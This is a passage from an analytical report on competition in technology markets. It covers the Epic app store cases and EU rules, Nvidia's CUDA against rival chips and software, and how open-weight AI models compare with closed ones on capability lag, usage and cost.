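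An appeals court agreed in December 2025 that the 27% fee had violated the order, but ruled that Apple deserved some payment for its intellectual property, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). Apple can charge nothing until the trial court approves a rate, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *Apple loses bid to stay app commission process* (Swift and May, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to pause that process while Apple appealed to the Supreme Court, complaining of "delay, delay, delay".

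Google lost to Epic before a jury in December 2023. Apple makes every iPhone itself, so it needs no contracts to keep other companies' stores off them. Google had to make deals with phone manufacturers and large developers to protect its store, and Epic could show these deals to the jury. Android's greater openness therefore gave Epic more evidence against Google, though the judge in the Apple case and the jury in the Google case also defined the markets differently.

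Judge James Donato's order requires Google to carry competing app stores inside Google Play and share its catalogue of apps with them. The order lasts three years and applies only in the United States. Google and Epic tried to replace these terms with a settlement under which Google would review other stores and make approved ones easier to install. The economist Nancy Rose told the court that the settlement would probably not help Google's competitors overcome their network-effect disadvantage in time. The two companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*).

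Access to the catalogue is meant to address the same problem that Microsoft's applications barrier posed. Donato's order lets a new store open with every app on Google Play whose developer has not opted out. The technology writer John Gruber guesses that most large developers will opt out, except perhaps those that make games.

Google still handles the downloads and collects its fee on catalogue apps, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026). A competing store therefore cannot undercut Google's commission on them. To compete on price, it has to persuade developers to deal with it directly, and they have little reason to do so until it has users. According to The Next Web (2026), the store must also pay Google $5,000 a year and keep malware below 1% of installs.

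Google Play began carrying rival app stores on 22 July. At a hearing three weeks later, Epic's lawyer searched it for "store for apps" and got physical shops, including Walmart. Users who did find a rival store had to press "View" before they saw an "Install" button, a step that ordinary apps did not require. Judge Donato gave Google a week to fix such problems, according to *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than five months after the stores arrived, it is too early to tell how many users will switch.

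### A $10 purchase

The lawsuits have had a clearer effect on commissions. Google cut its rate from 30% to as low as 10%, according to The Next Web, and Thurrott's *Epic Games Settles with Google Worldwide* puts the separate charge for using Google's payment system at 5%. The table shows what an American developer keeps from a $10 purchase before tax. For developers who take payment directly, it deducts an assumed card processing fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American price.

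| How the customer pays | Store's commission | Payment processing | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either store, old 30% terms | $3.00 | Included | $7.00 |
| Link from an iPhone app, 2024 to April 2025 | $2.70 | $0.59 | $6.71 |
| Link from an iPhone app, now | $0 | $0.59 | $9.41 |
| Google's payment system, lowest current rate | $1.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| Another payment system on Android, same rate | $1.00 | $0.59 | $8.41 |

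Apple's first response to the court order made outside payments more expensive than payments through its own system, so developers had little reason to offer them. Google began charging for outside payments on 1 October 2026, according to its Google Play policy page. If it charges the same 10% on them, a developer saves nothing on a $10 purchase and saves money only on purchases above about $14. Many Android purchases carry a rate higher than 10%. Apple still normally charges large developers 30% on iPhone purchases made through its own system.

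### What changed in Europe

The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android contracts. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the part of the decision about revenue sharing across a range of devices and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the judgment to make abuse cases easier to win, partly because the Commission does not always have to prove that a practice could exclude an equally efficient competitor.

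The fine had little effect on search. After 2018 Google let European manufacturers license the Play Store without Search and Chrome, reportedly for up to $40 a phone, and paid those that installed them anyway. New phones later showed users a choice of search engines. In 2025 Google still handled more than 90% of mobile searches in Europe, according to StatCounter.

The result was different in Russia, where a 2017 settlement between Google and the competition authority also led to a choice of search engine. The local company Yandex's share of Android searches rose from under 40% to over 50% in about two years. Yandex was already well known from desktop computers. A choice screen seems to help a competitor that people already want, and few Europeans wanted another search engine.

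The EU's Digital Markets Act has applied to Apple and Google since March 2024. It requires them to allow other app stores and to let developers tell customers about outside offers. Apple opened European iPhones to other stores but introduced new terms that charged developers €0.50 a year for each installation of an app beyond the first million. A free app with 10 million European users would owe €4.5 million a year under these terms, although developers could stay on the old ones. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers, and Apple changed its fees again.

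Few users moved at first. Epic had hoped its mobile store would reach 100 million installations across Android phones worldwide and European iPhones by the end of 2024, but it reported 29 million and blamed Apple's warning screens. By Epic's count, 65% of the European iPhone users who started to install its store gave up, and this share fell to about 25% after Apple simplified the process in 2025. Epic is not a neutral source, but a drop this large suggests Donato was right to care about one extra button.

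Setapp, a subscription service for apps, closed its European iPhone store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complex and changing terms. Lower commissions have not obviously helped customers either. A 2025 study that Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers whose commission fell under the new European terms left more than 90% of their prices unchanged or raised them. Developers so far seem to have kept most of the savings, though the study covered only a few months and prices may take longer to adjust.

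### Security and developer verification

Apple and Google justify their control partly on security grounds. A store that reviews apps can block malware before it reaches a phone, and most users cannot judge whether an unknown app is safe. Google claims that malware is 90 times more common in apps from outside Google Play than in apps from the store, according to a summary by daily.dev. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified in 2021 that the Mac, which lets people install programs from anywhere, had an unacceptable level of malware.

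Google's figure does not show what would happen if reputable stores competed with Google Play. Sources outside Google Play range from Samsung's store to websites that offer pirated games, and the worst of them could account for most of the malware. In Europe, Apple still checks and signs apps that other stores sell, so it can review apps for security without running the only store. It also still sells Macs on which users can install what they like. The need for review does not justify a commission of any particular size.

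Google is introducing a check that will eventually apply to apps from any source. Developers must confirm their identity with Google and register their apps, or users won't be able to install them in the normal way. As Google (2026) had announced, the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, initially for seven stores, including Google Play, Samsung's and Xiaomi's. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout will start in January 2027 and reach every source of apps over several months. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

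Under Google's rule, experienced users can still install unregistered apps through a longer process with extra warnings, or by connecting the phone to a computer. The campaign group Keep Android Open overstates the rule when it says that Google will block every such app with "no opt-out". But Epic's experience in Europe suggests that many people would give up partway through the longer process.

Google reports that registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations. This figure is a poor measure of how many developers the rule affects, because a small number of popular apps account for so many installations. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, calls the rule an "existential threat". It builds many apps from their published code and signs them with its own key, which does not fit a system that links each app to a verified developer.

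Verification identifies an app's developer without checking what the app does. It may deter criminals who return under a new name after each ban, although some will use stolen or borrowed identities. It also lets Google block a developer in every store, just as courts are forcing it to admit competing stores. The rule applies only to certified Android devices, which carry Google's proprietary programs. A manufacturer can avoid it by using only Android's open-source core, but its phones outside China would then lack Google Play.

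## Nvidia's CUDA against open software for AI chips

Google kept control of Android through proprietary programs that other phone makers needed. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, also relies on proprietary software, but its software, CUDA, officially runs only on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. It gives CUDA away and charges for the chips. Of the roughly $100 billion Nvidia earned from AI computing in 2024, about $2 billion came from software and cloud services, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

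OpenCL, an open alternative to CUDA, appeared in 2008 with the support of most of the industry, including Nvidia, but it never became important in AI. The competitors that have gained the most ground since then, such as Google, have mostly done so with chips that a single company controls.

### From an AI program to a chip

Developers usually write AI models in a framework, most often PyTorch, which supplies operations such as multiplying two matrices. For each operation, the framework looks for a routine that performs it on the chip in use. Engineers write some of these routines by hand and collect them in libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN, while a compiler generates others from a more general description. Once the framework has found a routine, the driver loads it onto the chip and starts it.

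A routine has to be tailored to a chip to run fast on it. AI chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from main memory, so a good routine cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the chip's small internal memory and reuses each block as often as possible. A block size that suits one chip may be too big for another's internal memory, or leave much of it unused.

| Layer | Software on Nvidia's chips | Open or closed |
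|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Open source, and runs on other companies' chips |
| Compiler | Nvidia's own, or Triton | Nvidia's is closed; Triton is open source |
| Libraries | cuDNN and others | Mostly closed, and for Nvidia's chips only |
| Driver | Nvidia's | Partly open source, but Nvidia controls it |

A program written entirely in PyTorch can therefore move to another chip with few changes, as long as somebody has supplied good routines for that chip. Chris Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6*, explains that supplying them has become harder because engineers could once write the few important routines by hand, but PyTorch now has thousands of operations. Supporting 2,000 operations on five types of chip would take 10,000 handwritten routines. A compiler would need only 2,000 general descriptions and one module for each chip, although the routines it generates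 are often slower than the best handwritten ones.

### Why OpenCL did not replace CUDA

Apple wrote the first version of OpenCL and gave it to the Khronos Group, an industry body that publishes royalty-free standards and had about 160 members by 2025, according to Ashbaugh's *OpenCL Working Group Update* (2025). Each chip maker wrote its own compiler and driver, and Khronos tested whether these followed the specification.

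A chip that passed the tests could run OpenCL programs, but not necessarily fast. *Parallel Programming Models for Heterogeneous Many-Cores* (2020) calls the ability to run the same program on different chips code portability, and the ability to run it fast on each of them performance portability. A program tuned for one company's chip was unlikely to perform as well on another's.

*A Benchmark Set of Highly-efficient CUDA and OpenCL Kernels* (2019) measured how much speed routines lose on chips they were not tuned for. In one example, code tuned for an old Nvidia graphics card, the GTX 750, processed 381 gigabytes per second on the newer RTX 2080 Ti, 70% of what the newer card could do with code tuned for it. Both cards are Nvidia's, so the loss occurs even between generations of one company's chips. Performance was much worse when code moved between graphics chips and ordinary processors,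 and some finely tuned routines failed to run at all on chips with fewer resources.

Somebody therefore has to repeat the tuning for each new chip. Nvidia does this for its own chips, and its customers benefit when they update their libraries. Nobody had the same responsibility for OpenCL across all the companies that supported it.

Translating a program from CUDA to OpenCL was comparatively easy. *A Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL* (Karimi, Dickson and Hamze, 2010) found that converting a CUDA routine took minimal changes with Nvidia's compiler, and more with the compiler from ATI, the graphics company AMD had bought. *NLSEmagic* (2012), which describes a physics program written in CUDA, notes that CUDA code generally ran faster than equivalent OpenCL code, but that further tuning could nearly close the gap. A scientist who already had an Nvidia card had little reason to do that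 extra work.

OpenCL's backers also had their own products to favour. Lattner, whose company Modular sells an alternative to CUDA, blames OpenCL's problems on companies developing the standard together while competing with each other, which Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5* calls "open coopetition". Plushcap's *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?* summarizes his other complaints, that OpenCL had no common reference implementation and that its committee moved too slowly for AI.

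The companies' behaviour supports him. By the time OpenCL 3.0 appeared in 2020, Nvidia had little reason to promote an alternative to CUDA, AMD's OpenCL drivers were "a mess" and Apple had deprecated the standard it started, according to AnandTech's *Khronos Announces OpenCL 3.0*. Many chip makers had never implemented the features added after version 1.2. Version 3.0 made those features optional, so programmers could not count on them. Khronos still develops OpenCL and presented version 3.1 in 2026.

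OpenCL's history resembles OSI's in some ways, but OpenCL had working software within about a year. It arrived before modern AI did, so CUDA's head start cannot have been decisive by itself. Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, attributes CUDA's success to good execution, long investment, close ties with AI frameworks and some luck. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained with CUDA on two Nvidia gaming cards, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers copied the approach and wrote frameworks that relied on CUDA. From then on, CUDA had a network effect like that of Windows, because new AI software appeared first on the chips that most researchers already had.

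### How far the challengers have got

AMD offers the most direct alternative. Its ROCm software is mostly open source and imitates CUDA's programming interface closely enough that a tool can automatically convert much of a CUDA program. GO Markets reports that analysts estimate AMD's share of the market for AI chips at about 10%, up from low single digits two years earlier. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is about 3 million chips per customer, though AMD still has to deliver most of them.

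AMD remains far smaller than Nvidia. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts AMD's latest quarterly data-centre revenue at $6.7 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. That total includes sales of ordinary server processors, whereas Nvidia averaged $37 billion a quarter from AI computing alone between February and October 2025.

OpenAI released Triton, an open-source language, in 2021 so that programmers could write fast routines without managing every detail of the hardware. PyTorch can generate Triton code automatically, and Triton's compiler supports both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which could make the choice of chip matter less. But developers who want the highest possible speed still write for a particular chip. FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine from 2024, relies on special features of Nvidia's H100.

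*Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (Lattner, 2025) lists Triton and Google's XLA compiler among the "hopeful alternatives" that rose and fell. This is too harsh on XLA. It never displaced CUDA on Nvidia's chips, but Google uses it to run its Gemini models on Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

TPUs are now the strongest challenge to Nvidia. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are also faster. New computing capacity across the industry has been growing by about 26% a quarter, so TPUs gained ground quickly, though one quarter with a new chip model may exaggerate the trend.

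Google has begun to sell its TPUs, which it once kept for itself and its cloud customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in one week of October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. Broadcom's chief executive, who has a financial interest in TPU sales, says the latest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

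Amazon's Trainium has fewer outside users. Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, which Amazon programs through its own Neuron software.

Huawei's Ascend chips also have their own software, CANN. Ascend chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025, nearly all of them in China. Koh (2026) reports in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 chips of a newer Ascend model in Inner Mongolia and to develop programming tools with Huawei.

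### Nvidia's market share

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from 50% to 90%. The 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The 2026 figures come, in order, from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, Huxiu, Koh, and the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

| Date | What the estimate covers | Nvidia's share |
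|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Number of AI chips sold | About 50% |
| End of 2025 | AI computing capacity in use | Over 66% |
| May 2026 | AI chip market | About 70% |
| August 2026 | AI accelerator market | About 90% |
| November 2026 | High-end data-centre chips | About 80% |
| November 2026 | AI computing power | About 60% |

The highest figures probably leave out chips that companies make for themselves. Shares of 90% for Nvidia and 10% for AMD would leave nothing for Google, the second-largest supplier. Measuring by revenue also raises Nvidia's share because its chips are expensive. If Nvidia supplied 60% of computing capacity and charged twice as much as its competitors per unit of capacity, it would receive 75% of the revenue.

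Capacity is the best measure of who supplies AI computing, but estimates of it are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its specified maximum speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Actual performance can differ, and the high end of most estimates is about twice the low end. Google was second on this measure, with Amazon, AMD and Huawei well behind.

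Even with a 66% share, Nvidia alone would add nearly 4,400 points to the concentration index used earlier for the cloud, where the whole market scored about 1,370. Nvidia's share is likely to fall. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips, which include TPUs and Trainium, will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for general-purpose AI graphics chips.

### Software lock-in or better hardware?

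Nvidia may lead because leaving CUDA would be expensive for customers, or because its chips are better and easier to get in large numbers. If software is the main obstacle to switching, large buyers should leave first, because the cost of moving a program does not rise much with the number of chips that run it.

Suppose that moving to a competitor costs $20 million in engineering and makes computing 20% cheaper. A company that spends $5 million a year on computing would save $1 million a year and need 20 years to recover the cost, while one that spends $5 billion a year would recover it in about a week.

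Most of Nvidia's competitors depend on a few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, and Meta and Microsoft bought most of AMD's in 2024. Large buyers can also gain without switching away from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argues that Google's TPUs are cheap enough to benefit a customer "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia will offer better terms to keep that customer.

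Researchers with smaller budgets have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks which chips AI papers name and finds that Nvidia's challengers have gained little ground. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year but reached only 472, fewer than half as many as Apple's. Some of this reflects which chips universities own and cloud companies rent out, so software does not explain all of it. TechSpot gives more direct evidence of software's role, reporting that several start-ups designed chips for training AI models and that most of them failed because of software.

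But OpenAI still mostly uses Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Lock-in cannot explain this, because OpenAI developed Triton and has the engineers and budget to switch to other chips. Nor does lock-in easily explain why Nvidia's dominance is extending to inference (running finished models), as Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*. Inference should be easier to move than training because it needs fewer kinds of routine.

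Supply is a better explanation for these large customers. AI companies want more chips than they can get, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, including Google's, Amazon's and AMD's. Three companies make most of the special memory these chips need. Huxiu reports that Nvidia has secured TSMC's advanced production capacity through a long partnership and releases a new design almost every year. During a shortage, a supplier's market share depends heavily on how many chips it can get made, even if customers would be willing to use another brand.

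China provides a partial test, because US export controls have restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips there since 2022, giving Chinese developers an unusually strong reason to leave CUDA. But Huawei cannot use TSMC and must rely on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the largest one in the United States. Smuggled chips may provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Some buyers may want them for CUDA, but China is so short of computing power that buyers would probably want them whatever software they used.

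Software seems to matter most to small buyers and new chip makers, while supply limits the largest buyers more than software does. Many small companies avoid the software problem by paying for access to a finished model. A company that uses Claude may already be running on Trainium without having written any code for it.

Either lock-in or a shortage would let Nvidia charge high prices, so its profits alone do not show which is responsible. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's profit margin is about 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. If the shortage is the main reason, that margin should shrink once TSMC and the memory makers catch up with demand. If the margin stays high after that, lock-in will look like the better explanation.

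## Open-weight models against closed models

A company that pays for access to a finished AI model still has to choose between closed models, such as Claude or GPT-6, and open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper to use. They handled most of the traffic on two services that pass requests to many companies' models. But most spending still went to closed models, according to the latest figures.

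### What a download includes

A user who downloads a model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, can run the model on private machines, keep sensitive data there, and fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, alter it or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable releases, none of which met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The definition requires developers to disclose enough about their training data for a skilled person to build a comparable model, and they usually don't. Some releases are complete, however. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published its model's weights, data and training code.

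If an open-weight model gives bad advice about drug doses, a hospital can fine-tune it on better examples. But without the training data, the hospital can't find out which documents caused the error or whether they caused others. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that the original developer's decisions "become the defaults downstream".

Many users also lack the hardware. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs at least eight servers with eight chips each, according to NeuronFeed. At the $30,000 Jensen Huang quoted for a B200 chip, 64 chips alone would cost about $1.9 million. Smaller models need much less hardware but are weaker. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the leader on an index where the top score was about 60, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below.

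Most users of large open models therefore rent them from a host. They still benefit from the open weights, because hosts compete to run the same model. If one host raises its price, a customer can switch to another without changing models. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one interface, can choose among more than 80 hosts and other providers, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026).

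### Why outsiders' fixes do not add up

Linux improves through thousands of small changes to separate parts of its code. Nobody can improve a model's weights this way, because no particular group of weights holds, say, the model's knowledge of medicine. Fine-tuning instead changes many weights slightly.

Suppose two teams start from the same model. One teaches it medicine and raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, while the other teaches it law and lowers the same weight to 0.44. Averaging the two models puts that weight back at 0.50. With enough conflicts like this, the combined model could lose much of what both teams added. Merging models sometimes works, but people have to test the result because they can't review it line by line. When the developer trains a new model from scratch, the old changes no longer fit it.

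Outsiders can still help indirectly. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) compares open models with Linux and notes that outsiders mainly generate fine-tuning data, applications and evidence of how people use a model. The developer can use what it learns from these to improve the next generation, but the current release does not change. The developer decides which lessons to use and whether to release the next model's weights.

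Improvements do accumulate in other parts of the technology. Companies that host models share open-source programs for running them, such as vLLM, and one company's improvement can help them all. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that Chinese developers also build on each other's published methods. Lambert, who works on open models, thinks they could win at the frontier only through a fundamental innovation, such as a way to merge and share expert models or a hundredfold fall in training costs.

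### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open one reaching it. Estimates for recent models range from about two to ten months. The first four rows below come, in order, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Epoch AI, Mozilla, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). The last two come from a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests.

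| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Index of many tests, on the day of release | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
| Another index, averaged from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task that models complete half the time | 4.4 months |
| Time taken to match two leading closed models from late 2025 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

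The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model arrives. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. On the index that day, Kimi scored 337, Ergo 323, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, 368.

This also means the average lag over time is longer than the lag at release. If a new open model appeared every 60 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise to 124 days just before the next release and average 94. Epoch AI reports an average, which is one reason its figure is higher than Kimi's lag at release. The gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

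Mozilla used data from METR, an independent organisation that compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If a closed model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, the best open model would succeed at half of tasks that take about 7 hours.

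Mozilla also estimated that the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. But Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and Lambert wrote in February that a gap of about six months was "holding steady".

Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open models took to match the first important closed model in each of three periods. Open models took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, an early leader in long tasks that require software tools. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves in each period. These times measure how long an early lead lasts, but closed developers have usually released better models by the time an open model matches the first one.

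Open models trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can train models on tasks that resemble a public test, or fail to remove its answers from the training data, but both are less likely when the test is secret. Some of the difference may also arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a poorly configured host lowers the score.

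The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from pictures, and one of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Open models are closest in coding. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led the closed models in designing web pages, but Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work. Elo, a rating system from chess, turns a difference in ratings into an expected share of wins:

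1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

Graders would therefore prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. That is a real advantage, but many customers might accept the other model at a lower price. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

Outsiders' comparisons can't include models that developers have finished but not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and Anthropic may have waited 114 days to release a model of the Fable generation. Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would give nearly seven months. The true lag would be smaller, because Moonshot presumably also had its model for some time before release.

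### How followers stay close

Developers of open models can learn from closed ones through distillation. They send a strong model many questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. This can be cheap. In November 2025 GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $10,000, plus a smaller charge for the questions.

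Closed developers' terms generally forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. Lambert nevertheless thinks that constant training of this kind, called distillation, probably explains much of how open models keep up. A developer can't rely on distillation to take the lead, because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from.

Distillation may also be getting less useful because developers now do more of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) calls distillation "not a panacea" and predicts that restricting it would not determine how close open models stay to closed ones. Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and enough computing power to repeat many advances once they know what to aim for.

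Closed developers may gain more from reinforcement learning because they have more users doing real work. People write software with Claude Code and Codex, and Anthropic and OpenAI could use the successes and failures to train better models. Azoulay and his co-authors expected this kind of advantage. A company that releases its weights learns much less when people run the model on their own machines or through another host.

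### What people use and what they pay

In 2025 customers used open models much less than the models' prices and scores would suggest. Nagle and Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) and found that closed models processed 80% of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Those two figures imply that closed models took about 96% of the revenue.

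Customers often chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that switching in all these cases would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025.

That total is very uncertain. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and other ways of scaling up its figures give savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. If public benchmarks overstate the quality of open models, some customers who paid more for closed models were getting better work. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may also have chosen closed models because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not separate the effects of these reasons.

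Use of open models then grew very quickly. The table includes figures from Vercel, which hosts websites and runs a similar gateway, and from Databricks, which sells data software to large companies. Vercel published its figures for April and July. Its figures for August come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and those for October come from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). OpenRouter's November figure comes from SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), and the Databricks figure comes from Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

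| Date | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenRouter | About 20% | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| October 2026 | Vercel | Over 70% | Not given |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter | 71.7% | Not given |
| November 2026 | Databricks | 30.9% | Not given |

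In August, Vercel's customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, so token counts make open models look much more important commercially than they are. Token counts also overstate growth in spending. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending on OpenRouter rose only 7.6-fold between January and November.

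OpenRouter's users also probably care more about price than most customers do, since they chose a service that makes it easy to compare and switch models. OpenRouter's figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes closed models look less popular than they are.

But OpenRouter's figures also leave out open models that people run themselves or rent directly from a host. The host Fireworks processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, or about 280 trillion a week, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The ten most used models on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* together processed about 147 trillion in a week in early December. More than half of those tokens went through a single version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, so one popular cheap model can change the open share a lot.

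The Databricks figure may be a better guide to which models large companies use. Open models' share of tokens there quadrupled from 7.3% in July, but closed models still processed more than two thirds.

### Getting open models into production

Developers often try an open model without building a finished product on it. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026 (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). Of those who answered, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed models to be used in a working product or service.

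Only 17% of developers complained that open models did not perform well enough. More mentioned infrastructure costs (27%), security or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficulty of deployment (23%). Larger companies were better than smaller ones at getting closed models into production, but no better with open ones. Mozilla infers that the problem is a lack of tools rather than money. Its figures only partly support this, since infrastructure cost was the most common complaint.

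A team that downloads an open model's weights has to find chips, install updates and deal with failures, or pay a host to do it. The price of a closed model covers most of this work. Hosts now do much of what Red Hat did for Linux, but a developer that gave away its weights earns nothing when another company hosts the model, unless the licence requires payment.

### Are open models still the best buy?

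A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per completed task, because it may need more tokens than another model or fail more often. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by Village, a vendor of datasets and AI tools, compares models by the estimated cost of completing a task. For each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task, it identifies the most capable model available.

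By the end of October 2026, an open-weight model was the best choice at 3% of these budgets, down from 41% in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra had become the best choice across much of the range. Village's figures from the end of earlier quarters show how often the lead has changed.

| End of quarter | Share of budgets where an open model was best |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 42% |
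| First quarter of 2025 | 7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 52% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 26% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 41% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 20% |

The high shares usually came from a single release, often from DeepSeek, and closed developers soon responded with cheaper models. Closed developers can distil their own best models without breaking anyone's terms of use. Anthropic released the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5.

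The 3% figure exaggerates how much worse open models are. Suppose a closed model scores 61 and costs 4 cents a task, while an open one scores 60 and costs 4.1 cents. The open model wins at no budget, although few customers would notice the difference. The result also depends on the range of budgets. When Village widened the range to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost, open models' share rose to 16%, because tiny open models still win at the lowest budgets. Village used the prices of hosted services, so a company that already owns suitable chips might do better with an open model.

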